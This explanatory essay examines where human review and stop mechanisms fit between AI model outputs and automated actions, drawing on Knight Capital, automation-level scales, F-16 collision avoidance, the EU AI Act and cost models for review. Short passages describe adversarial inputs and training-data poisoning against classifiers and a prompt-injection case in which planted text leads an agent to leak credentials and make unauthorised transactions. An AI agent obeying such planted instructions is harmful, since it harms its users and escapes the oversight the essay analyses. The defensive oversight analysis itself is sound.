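# Human checks between an AI model's output and automated action

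## What happens when a model's output starts the next step by itself?

A machine-learning model is a program that uses patterns from its training examples to turn an input into an output. It might turn a photograph into the label "stop sign", a day of network traffic into a warning, or a written request into computer code. In an advisory system, the output goes to a person, who decides what to do. In an automated system, it goes to another machine or program, which acts on it. A car brakes, a valve closes, or a software agent (a program in which a language model picks and carries out a series of actions) deletes a file. Designers of automated systems can still have a person review the output before the system acts, or give a person the means to stop the system while it runs. Whether they should depends on how far the effects of a wrong output spread before something stops them, and on the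 drawbacks of relying on a person to do so.

The same model can alert a person or trigger an action automatically. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), a policy paper on attacks against machine learning, describes a model that learns what normal traffic looks like on a company's network. When every computer switches on at four on a Saturday morning and starts sending out masses of data, the model's output triggers a text message to the security staff. Someone can read the message and recognise, say, a planned backup. The paper also mentions a more drastic use of a model's output, cutting a network's internet access to contain a data leak. If the alarm triggered that cutoff directly, a false alarm would take the company offline before anyone had looked at it.

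A system's recommendation can in practice become the decision, even when a person has the final say. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously.

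### One wrong output, step by step

Herpig's simplest case is a car that stops at stop signs. A camera turns the scene into a digital image, the model classifies the image, and the label "stop sign" triggers a signal to the brakes. A speed sensor then feeds data back so the system can adjust the braking until the car stops in the right place.

Suppose the camera delivers a sharp picture of a stop sign, but the model gives it the wrong label. The rule "brake at a stop sign" and the brakes both work correctly, but the rule issues no command, so the car enters the junction at full speed. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who else is there. If the model instead detects a stop sign where none exists, the same working rule and brakes make the car stop hard on an open road with traffic behind it.

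*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), which models self-driving cars as a series of stages, defines a propagated error as one triggered by faulty input from an earlier stage. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, sets a stricter condition for a "cascade error": the failing step must contain no new mistake, and it would probably have come out right if the result it inherited had been right. Inspecting the failing step alone therefore finds no mistake.

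The feedback loop can make matters worse. Herpig points out that an attacker could make a failed brake report that the car is slowing down, and the model's next outputs would be based on that false report. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes a slower version in software agents, where bad outcomes are fed back as "evidence" for later reflection and learning.

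### Why the error keeps going

Errors can build up quickly when a program acts without human approval, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the firm's router, the program that passed customers' orders to the stock market, sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 small ones, according to the law firm WilmerHale's account of the regulator's order. That is nearly 1,500 orders a second. The loss came to more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute on average. The fault lay in discontinued code rather than a learned model, but the kind of program hardly matters once its orders reach the market without anyone approving them.

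Knight's staff had a chance to intervene. Before the market opened, Finance Magnates reported, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error, but the firm did not act on them that day. Knight had never designed these messages as alerts. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also faulted the firm's review of its safeguards, which had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, instead of considering risks such as a malfunction in the order router.

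Even a slow automated system can spread an error widely, because it applies the same misreading of a rule to every file it handles, while a clerk's misreading affects only the files on one desk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human review. Physical machines have a similar problem. Herpig notes that an attacker who corrupts the training data for a model that recognizes stop signs can potentially plant the same weakness in every car that uses the model.

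Errors also last because later steps use earlier outputs without checking them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that had to calculate the average error of weather forecasts. After an error message, the agent fixed only half of a formula, so the code divided by 121, the number of latitudes in the data, instead of 240, the number of longitudes. This made the figure that the task had asked for about 40 per cent too large. The same factor inflated the results for both forecasting systems, so the ratios, percentages and ranking were still correct, and the agent suspected nothing when it reviewed its own work. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests coding agents on software that grows over many stages, a single early mistake can break tests across dozens of later stages, making the original fault hard to trace.

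The risk of errors compounding across automated steps is easy to exaggerate. A common calculation assumes ten steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and concludes that the whole chain comes out right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage pipeline for reviewing scientific literature, gives this figure but says it substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors along the way, some stages run ordinary statistical software, and many mistakes do not cause others (a misclassified study, for example, is simply missing from the analysis).

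Another pipeline showed a similar pattern. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, found an error rate of 31 per cent in one of its final judging steps when the earlier steps were clean and 47 per cent when they were not. The errors were unevenly spread across papers, and errors passed on from earlier steps may not explain the whole gap. Most of the final errors still arose late, from clean inputs. Cases with flawed earlier steps accounted for only about 16 per cent of the final errors on that path and 3 per cent on a second one.

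How far an error spreads depends partly on how the system is arranged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares several arrangements. In a straight pipeline, a mistake in retrieving information may affect every later step. If a coordinating program checks the work of several agents against independent evidence, the same mistake can stay local, unless the coordinator gives them all the same false premise. Self-driving cars similarly run several modules in parallel within a stage, so that the others can compensate if one fails. An automated chain passes an error on unless someone has built in a comparison, a limit or a human check to stop it.

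The last step, from output to action, deserves the most care because many actions cannot be undone. A wrong number in a draft can be corrected, but correcting an agent does not return money it has already sent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the example of a malicious instruction, planted in text that an agent reads, that leads the agent to leak login credentials and then make unauthorised transactions.

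### Where wrong outputs come from

Some wrong outputs are ordinary errors. A model generalises from examples, and it gets some inputs wrong even when they closely resemble those examples.

Other failures come from unfamiliar conditions. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes the failure to unusual lighting and to obstacles that were rare in the training data. It warns against assuming that systems reliably hand over to a person in such conditions. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to pass the decision to a person.

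Attackers also cause some wrong outputs deliberately. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Nicolas Papernot explained how an attacker finds a small change to an input that makes a model fail. Training calculates how the model's error responds to its internal parameters and adjusts them to reduce the error. The attacker runs a similar calculation on the input and adjusts it to increase the error. Herpig lists physical versions, including altered stop signs and glasses designed to defeat facial recognition, and observes that people often cannot tell the manipulated input from a normal one.

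A person checking the model's label may still see a plain stop sign where the label is wrong, but only if they can see the road itself, not just the label.

### Fewer wrong outputs, or less harm from each

Preventive measures such as better training data, more testing and protection against tampering reduce the number of wrong outputs. Damage mitigation is meant to limit the harm from those that still occur. Total damage is roughly the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the average harm from each, and a human check mainly reduces the average harm.

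Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the product once more, so that the check gets a factor of its own:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the model fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm once it occurs. If every executed failure does harm, as they assume, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a wrong output is carried out. A person who must approve each output can lower that probability. A person who halts a system already running can also reduce E[S | H]. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, each minute sooner would have saved about $10 million.

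Their worked example is a lender with 1,000 credit applications a month, a 3 per cent failure rate and a loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. If 85 per cent of the failures go through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85 per cent of them, it falls to $225,000. Cutting the failure rate to 1 per cent instead, with no extra reviewing, would bring the loss down to $425,000. All these inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that reviewers catch 85 per cent of failures. The reviewers' wages and time belong in a separate calculation of whether the check saves money.

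The formula also treats prevention and checking as independent, which is its weakest point. Srivastava and Sah concede that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight. An organisation that counts on its reviewers may also test less, so the check lowers one factor in the formula while raising another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. According to the EDPS, its providers had relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

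### A person before the next step

Herpig's paper is an early proposal to use human checks as a security measure for machine learning. Herpig notes that most applications belong to larger networks. If several models depend on one another, an attacker who compromises one may automatically cause wrong decisions in those that follow, a "cascade of automated decisions with high impact". As one possible safeguard, he proposes that a person must always approve certain model decisions before they trigger further actions. He had attackers in mind, but the approval step works the same way for accidental errors, because the reviewer doesn't need to know why an output is wrong.

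The paper is a policy analysis without any tests, and Herpig doesn't specify which decisions need approval or how often the person would be right. He acknowledges that extreme speed, as with hypersonic missiles, may rule out human involvement. He also calls for staff training against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. A year later, in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, Herpig (2020) recommended a human fail-safe in high-risk settings "whenever feasible", but added that it was not a complete solution because it can suggest human control where there is none.

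Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long required human decisions at specific points, according to *Human In The Loop*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE. The term "human in the loop" also covers people who label training data. In automated action, it means more narrowly that the system does not carry out a chosen action until a person approves it. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it keeps acting even if that person is asleep.

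The system can wait for a person's decision only within the time budget, which is the time between the model's output and the last moment a person could still prevent the damage. For a loan application, this may be days. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so it reaches a stop sign 60 metres away in about four seconds, and braking takes up part of that time. The designer has to specify a safe state, such as a stopped car or a closed valve, that the system enters if no valid decision arrives in time.

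Every check gives a person a chance to stop damage, but it also adds delay and labour. It can introduce errors too, because the person may approve a wrong output or block a correct one. The EDPS cites human-machine teams that fail because human slowness holds up the machine and human bias makes its results less consistent. Its later checklist, EDPS (2026), therefore calls for oversight in proportion to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere. *meta-pipe* requires a person to decide at five points, which its developers call trust-building mechanisms rather than proven improvements in quality. They write that it is still an empirical question whether those five decisions make the pipeline more or less accurate.

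## At which points can a person be placed between output and action?

A person can set limits before a system starts, approve its outputs one at a time, handle only selected outputs, veto an announced action, watch the system while it acts, or review its actions afterwards. These positions differ in cost, speed and what happens if the person does nothing. Because people are sometimes busy, absent or asleep, what happens without them matters about as much as what they do when they are paying attention.

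### Six positions

The earliest point is before the model produces any output. A person decides which actions the system may take and how far each may go, and the system acts by itself within those limits. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) calls the permitted set an "action envelope". Such an envelope might let a security program block a suspicious source of internet traffic for an hour, but not disconnect a server that holds customer data. Anything outside the envelope goes to a person for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system does not do it. If the person does nothing while the program is running, it keeps working within its limits. The danger is that limits set too wide will allow the same damage every time until somebody notices. Something other than the model also has to enforce the limits. Industrial plants often use an interlock,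 a fixed mechanism that blocks certain actions whatever the model's output.

When every output needs approval, the system prepares an action and an approval gate holds it until a person accepts or rejects it. A model might recommend a loan, but the bank pays out only after a loan officer signs. If the officer is away, the application waits. Software agents can request permission in the same way before they delete a file. This approach is unsafe when delay causes harm, as it would if a car needed approval to brake.

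Escalation saves labour by sending people only some of the outputs, usually those with a low confidence score or a lot at stake. A bank could grant small loans automatically and send large or doubtful ones to an officer. If the officer does nothing, the escalated cases wait, while all the others go through without review. The sorting rule therefore matters as much as the reviewer. Suppose a model processes 1,000 applications and gets 30 wrong, and the 100 with the lowest confidence scores include 20 of those errors. Even if the reviewer catches all 20, the other ten go through because their scores were too high to trigger a review.

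With a veto period, the system announces an action and carries it out when a countdown ends unless someone stops it, so inaction counts as approval. Gas fire-suppression systems in computer rooms often work this way. When the detectors register smoke, an alarm sounds and a countdown to the gas release starts, and a person who can see that there is no fire can hold down an abort button. A veto period makes sense where failing to act would be worse than acting wrongly. It would be a poor way to handle loan refusals, since an overloaded officer would confirm every refusal they didn't get to.

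When a person monitors a system, the system acts immediately and the person can intervene only while the action is running. For example, a car with driver assistance steers itself, and the driver takes over if it steers wrongly. If the driver does nothing, the car continues even when it is wrong. Taking over demands more of the person than a veto, because the system doesn't signal that a decision is due, so the person has to notice the problem before working out what to do.

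The last point at which a person can be placed is after the action. In one of Ghanem's examples, a system installs a security patch on a small group of computers first and automatically returns to the old version if something breaks. A person can then audit a sample of such changes. If nobody checks an action, it stands, along with any error in it. Review at this point works only for actions that somebody can still undo. The interval between reviews also matters, because a system that acts 200 times a day can repeat the same error up to 1,400 times before a weekly review.

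Many systems combine several of these checks. A bank could cap the size of automatic loans, escalate the doubtful ones and audit a sample of the rest.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before machine learning became common. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, and later work usually follows their version:

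| Level | What the computer does | Matching position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None (manual work) |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | None (advice) |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None (advice) |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None (advice) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval of every output |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Veto period |
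| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Watch, or later review |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Later review, if someone asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | None that a person can rely on |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None |

If the person does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Escalation does not fit a single level on the scale, because it puts some outputs at level 5 and the rest at level 7 or higher. Limits set beforehand do not fit a single level either, because they determine which actions the computer may take at all.

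A single number also can't fully describe a system that does several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The risk-scoring tool that Durham police used automated the analysis, while officers selected the decision and carried it out. A photocopier that sorts and staples automates the final stage, but a person still has to decide what to copy. The car that brakes at stop signs automates all four stages.

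A person checking at the decision stage depends on what the earlier stages pass on. If a remote supervisor sees only the label "no stop sign", approving or rejecting the car's decision to drive on adds very little. The supervisor needs the camera picture from the first stage.

For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation in acquiring and analysing information, provided it proved reliable. At the decision stage, they wanted the computer to do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4) in risky situations. The computer could thus track every aircraft and predict conflicts by itself, but a controller would choose how to resolve them.

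### Matching the position to the action

Levels describe a design but don't show which one to choose. Ghanem proposes a rule for choosing, based on five properties of each action. Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how fast. Ghanem considers this the most important property because it limits an error to a recoverable loss. Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the acting model. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or whether the action affects the protective system itself, for example its training data or detection thresholds.

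The five properties determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have, on a shorter scale from L0 (a person does the work) to L4:

| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4: the system acts, and people hear of it later or not at all | Easy to undo, mild consequences, good independent check, little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| L3: the system acts within preset limits, and a person can veto or halt it | Too little time for review, and either easy to undo or well checked; also any action that fails just one L4 condition | Blocking a traffic source, with automatic expiry |
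| L2: the system acts after a person approves | Severe consequences or hard to undo, with enough time for an informed review | Merging generated code that handles logins |
| L1: the system advises, and a person decides and acts | Poor independent check, with severe consequences or high exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have manipulated |

Some decisions stay with people whatever their scores. They include changing the limits themselves, retraining a model and switching off a safeguard.

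Verifiability is hard to judge when the checker is itself a learned model, because two models trained on similar material may share blind spots. Ghanem proposes to measure this with a ratio:

ρ = P(esc) / (P(emit) × P(miss))

P(emit) is the share of the first model's outputs that contain a flaw. P(miss) is the share of independently planted flaws that the checker misses. P(esc) is the share of all outputs that are flawed and get past the checker. Suppose a coding model puts a flaw into 10 per cent of its programs, and the checker misses 20 per cent of planted flaws. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of all programs are flawed and get past the checker. If 5 per cent do, ρ is 2.5, and the checker misses half of this model's flaws, compared with 20 per cent of the planted ones. People can also lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own. At L2,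 Ghanem therefore asks approvers to reach a judgement before they see the recommendation.

The rule treats two actions on the same website differently. The first is blocking the source of an attack that tries stolen passwords thousands of times a minute. This can run at L3 because a block is easy to undo and the attack would be over before anyone finished a review. A wrong block locks out a legitimate user for a while and then expires by itself. However, the attacker controls the traffic and might trick the system into blocking real customers, so a cap on the number of blocks is used to limit the damage.

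In the second, a coding model has rewritten part of the site's login code. A flaw could give intruders access to every account. Engineers can restore the old code in minutes, but they cannot retrieve data copied in the meantime. Automated tools will find some flaws but miss others, especially errors about which users may do what, because whether something is an error there depends on what the owner intended. Since the consequences are severe and there is time for a review, the rule allows L2 and a person must approve the change.

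The login case also shows a gap in the rule. If no independent tool can check the new code properly, the change has poor verifiability and severe consequences, which are the conditions for L1. The rule does not specify which level applies when an action meets both sets of conditions. Time-criticality is also confusing. Ghanem defines it as the time available divided by the time needed, so an urgent action gets a small number, yet the rule classes it as high. Each organisation also has to set its own thresholds for "high" and "low", so two companies could apply the same rule and place a person at different points.

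Ghanem calls the paper conceptual and reports no experiment testing these proposals, but lists predictions that could prove false. One is that when a system takes very many actions, auditing a sample of them within fixed limits catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one. The prediction would be wrong if approvers caught the same share of errors as the number of actions rose.

Ghanem cites evidence that unsupervised systems can do useful work. The rules barred human help in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those, and discovered 18 unknown flaws in real software. But a bad patch does less harm in a contest than in software that people rely on, and the result does not test the rule for choosing levels. The rule also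 covers only software security. Ghanem notes that physical systems would need separate treatment, because their actions are often irreversible.

### The F-16: the machine as the last resort

None of the five criteria directly measures the harm of failing to act, although Ghanem counts an attacker's gain from delay as a reason for more autonomy. In some systems, that harm determines where the person is placed. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in 2014, takes the controls from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. This reverses the usual roles, since the pilot acts while the machine monitors and can take over.

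*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart et al., 2011) describes a computer that keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The computer takes control only when that path would soon no longer clear the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands back control. The pilot can override it.

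The system must act early enough to prevent a crash, but if it acts too early, it takes control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and pilots would soon switch off a system that did this. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding collisions.

The time a pilot has to respond is the spare height divided by the rate of descent. In an invented example, if an aircraft is 900 metres above the ground, needs 600 metres to recover and is falling at 200 metres a second, the pilot has (900 − 600) / 200 = 1.5 seconds. Reading a request for approval would use up most of that time, and a pilot who had blacked out could not read it at all. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Aviation Week, 2016) includes cockpit footage of a student who blacked out in a hard turn. His aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet. The instructor, flying nearby,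 could only call on him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up from below 9,000 feet.

This design works because a needless pull-up usually just annoys the pilot for a few seconds, while a missed one destroys the aircraft and may kill the pilot. The system also relies on a map and a fixed calculation instead of a learned model, which makes its mistakes easier to predict. There would be less reason to give an automatic system the final decision if it often misjudged the danger.

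### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

In 2012, people at Knight Capital had to stop a malfunctioning automated order router. The SEC's order of October 2013 traces the loss of more than $460 million to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that ran the router. The eighth still held an old function, which the update accidentally switched back on. That function kept sending orders to the market after the router had filled the customers' requests.

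Knight had set a $2 million limit on total positions in the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order. Staff tracked positions with a tool that did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, so they had to remember the limit to notice that the firm had exceeded it. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

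That comes to $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router within the first second. Even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped it in less than a minute and a half, with a loss of around $14 million at the average rate. These figures are rough because the trades did not arrive at a steady rate, but no plausible limit would have let the router run for 45 minutes. Reviewing the trades afterwards could not replace a limit, because Knight could get rid of the shares only at whatever price the market offered.

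Knight also had no procedure for stopping the router. According to the SEC, engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made things worse. Under a stop procedure, staff halt the router first and then look for the fault. The procedure also has to specify in advance who may order the halt and what evidence is enough, since few employees will shut down a trading firm's main business on a suspicion. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset thresholds. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under that rule.

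### What general rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

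For most systems, the article lets providers choose a position, such as approval or supervision, as long as the measures are in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

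These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Japan relies on voluntary guidance. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* on 31 March 2026. The guidelines advise companies to ensure that people can control a system when necessary, to a degree that fits the severity and likelihood of harm, and to plan their response to emergencies in advance. They also advise companies to consider timely human intervention instead of leaving decisions to AI alone,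 to prevent unfair results. To counter automation bias, they suggest training people in what AI can and cannot do, and having approvers think through the grounds for a decision independently before they approve it.

The Japanese-language appendix lists over-reliance as a risk, including cases where a person makes the final decision but trusts the system too much to check. It also includes the risk that AI agents could get out of control as they connect with one another. Yet the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cautions companies against waiting until the risk is zero, because it regards waiting as a risk too.

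Version 1.2 of the guidelines adds definitions of AI agents and of "physical AI", meaning systems that sense their surroundings, work out how to reach a goal set by people, and act on it "without human intervention". According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), published by a Japanese law firm, the guidelines advise companies to build human judgement into both kinds of system and to give them only the access rights they need. If "without human intervention" is taken literally, a robot that asks for approval before every movement is not physical AI, so people have to exercise judgement either before the system acts, by setting limits, or afterwards, by reviewing what it did. Restricting access rights is one such limit, because an agent without permission to delete files cannot do so even when nobody is monitoring it.

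## When does a human check save more than it costs?

Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss leaves out the cost of the reviewers. A check saves money only if the damage it prevents is worth more than the reviewers' time, the delay, and the correct actions they block by mistake. For a single output, the comparison takes a few lines of algebra, but the inputs are hard to estimate, especially the probability that the output is wrong.

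### The rule for one output

Suppose an online shop uses a model to approve orders for shipping. An approved order is fraudulent with probability p, and shipping a fraudulent order loses the shop L. Shipping an honest order earns it B. A reviewer who checks the approved orders catches a share q of the fraudulent ones (the detection rate) and blocks a share f of the honest ones (the false-rejection rate). Each review costs c in wages and delay.

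Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one, the shop always pays c. It still loses L if the order is fraudulent and the reviewer misses it, and it loses B if the order is honest and the reviewer blocks it:

cost with review = c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)fB

The review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

pqL > c + (1 − p)fB

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it. The two are equal when the error probability is

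p* = (c + fB) / (qL + fB)

The shop should review an order whose probability of fraud is above p* and ship the others straight away.

Suppose a fraudulent order costs $500, an honest one earns $20 and a review costs $3. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly block 2 per cent of the honest orders. The break-even probability of fraud, p*, is then 3.40 / 400.40, or about 0.85 per cent. The threshold is low because a fraud costs far more than a review. Wrongly blocked orders have little effect on it, adding only about 40 cents per review. If an honest order earned $200, they would add about $4 and the threshold would roughly double.

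Losses usually differ from one output to the next, so ranking outputs by suspicion alone is a mistake. With the other figures unchanged, a review costing about $3.40 prevents $40 of expected damage on a $50,000 order with a 0.1 per cent chance of fraud, but only $2.40 on a $100 order with a 3 per cent chance, so only the first order is worth reviewing. The rule uses averages, which suits a shop with thousands of small losses, but a company that a single bad action could ruin has reason to review outputs well below p*.

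### Ten thousand orders a day

Suppose the shop's model approves 10,000 orders a day, 100 of them fraudulent. The shop can review no orders, all of them, or the 1,000 that look most suspicious, which include 70 of the frauds.

| Policy | Cost of reviewing | Fraud that gets through | Honest orders blocked | Total if q = 80% | Total if q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
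| Review everything | $30,000 | $10,000 | $3,960 | $43,960 | $63,960 |
| Review the 1,000 most suspect | $3,000 | $22,000 | $372 | $25,372 | $39,372 |

(The three middle columns are for q = 80 per cent.)

Reviewing only the 1,000 suspect orders saves four times as much as reviewing all 10,000, which saves about $6,000 a day. Of the suspect orders, 7 per cent are fraudulent, far above the threshold of 0.85 per cent. The other 9,000 contain only 30 frauds, or 0.33 per cent, and reviewing them would cost $30,588 in wages and lost sales to prevent $12,000 of fraud.

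If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the frauds, the threshold p* rises to 1.7 per cent. The average order has a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, which is now below the threshold, so reviewing everything costs almost $14,000 a day more than reviewing nothing. Full review breaks even when reviewers catch about 68 per cent of frauds. Selective review breaks even at just under 10 per cent, so even poor reviewers are worth paying if they see the right orders. A shop that assumes its reviewers catch 80 per cent, without measuring it, could lose money on full review every day without knowing it.

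At two minutes per order, reviewing 1,000 orders takes 33 hours, a full working day for about four people. Reviewing all 10,000 in a day would take 42 people. Review time also multiplies when one task needs many approvals, such as when a software agent must get permission before each of 20 steps.

### Letting the model pass on a case

To pick out the suspect outputs, the shop needs an estimate of p for each output. Many classifiers give a probability for every possible label and choose the label with the highest. That highest probability is the model's confidence, and it could be used to estimate p. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer, which is now called the reject option.

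Chow's rule has one input, d, which is the cost of declining to answer as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − d, because the expected cost of answering, one minus the confidence, is then no more than the cost of declining. In the shop, d is $3 divided by $500, or 0.6 per cent, so the model should approve an order by itself only if it is at least 99.4 per cent confident. This threshold equals p* for a reviewer who never makes a mistake (q = 1 and f = 0).

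Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. If a slightly stricter threshold sends another 100 cases to a person, each with an error probability of about 5 per cent, it removes about five errors from the automated decisions. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold, so nobody has to look up the right answers. But the calculation depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, and Chow's proof assumes that they are exactly right.

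A risk-coverage curve shows the same trade-off with measured errors. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a person, and risk is the error rate among those cases. In the shop, risk falls from 1 per cent at full coverage to 0.33 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its errors, risk would stay at 1 per cent no matter how many orders the shop reviewed.

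Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide the data for a real curve in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran an open-source model, Mirai, on 114,229 old screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from a single institution and asked what would have happened if the model had cleared the low-scoring ones without a radiologist. Radiologists had read all of the mammograms, so the records show which cancers they had caught.

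| Model clears scores up to | Coverage | Cancers among cleared images | Cancers per 1,000 cleared images (risk) | Of these cancers, caught by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 1.9 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 2.6 | 141 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 315 | 3.3 | 205 |
| Everything | 100% | 864 | 7.6 | 716 |

On this curve, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.20 would spare radiologists another 44,093 readings but miss 111 cancers that they had caught, or about one cancer per 400 readings. Over the same images, radiologists had also called back 3,359 women who turned out to be healthy, or about 30 per cancer. Whether people should read those images depends on how a health service weighs one cancer found early against 400 readings and 30 false alarms.

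Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the lower limit, 0.05, would cause no more cancers to be missed overall. The estimate assumes that radiologists with fewer images to read would catch 30 per cent of the cancers they had previously missed among the images they still read. They call that figure hypothetical, and without such a gain, the lower limit would cause 30 cancers to be missed.

### When the person is worse than the model

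Chow's rule treats every handover as equally useful, whoever receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example of how this can fail. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is unreliable on the rare kind that lacks pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, handing them over makes the results worse, and the model should decide them itself despite its low confidence.

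Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer as an alternative to Chow-style rejection. Developers train the model on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a person decided. Training minimizes the total error, counting the model's error on cases it decides and the person's error on cases it passes on. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every input.

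Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when consulting the person is free. The model should hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. With a price on each consultation, the gap between them has to be large enough to pay for it:

P(model wrong) − P(person wrong) > c / L

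If consulting a person costs $3 and an error costs $500, the person's error rate must be at least 0.6 percentage points lower than the model's for the check to break even. If the model is wrong on 20 per cent of unpigmented melanomas and the doctor is wrong on 30 per cent, referring 100 of them to the doctor adds ten errors.

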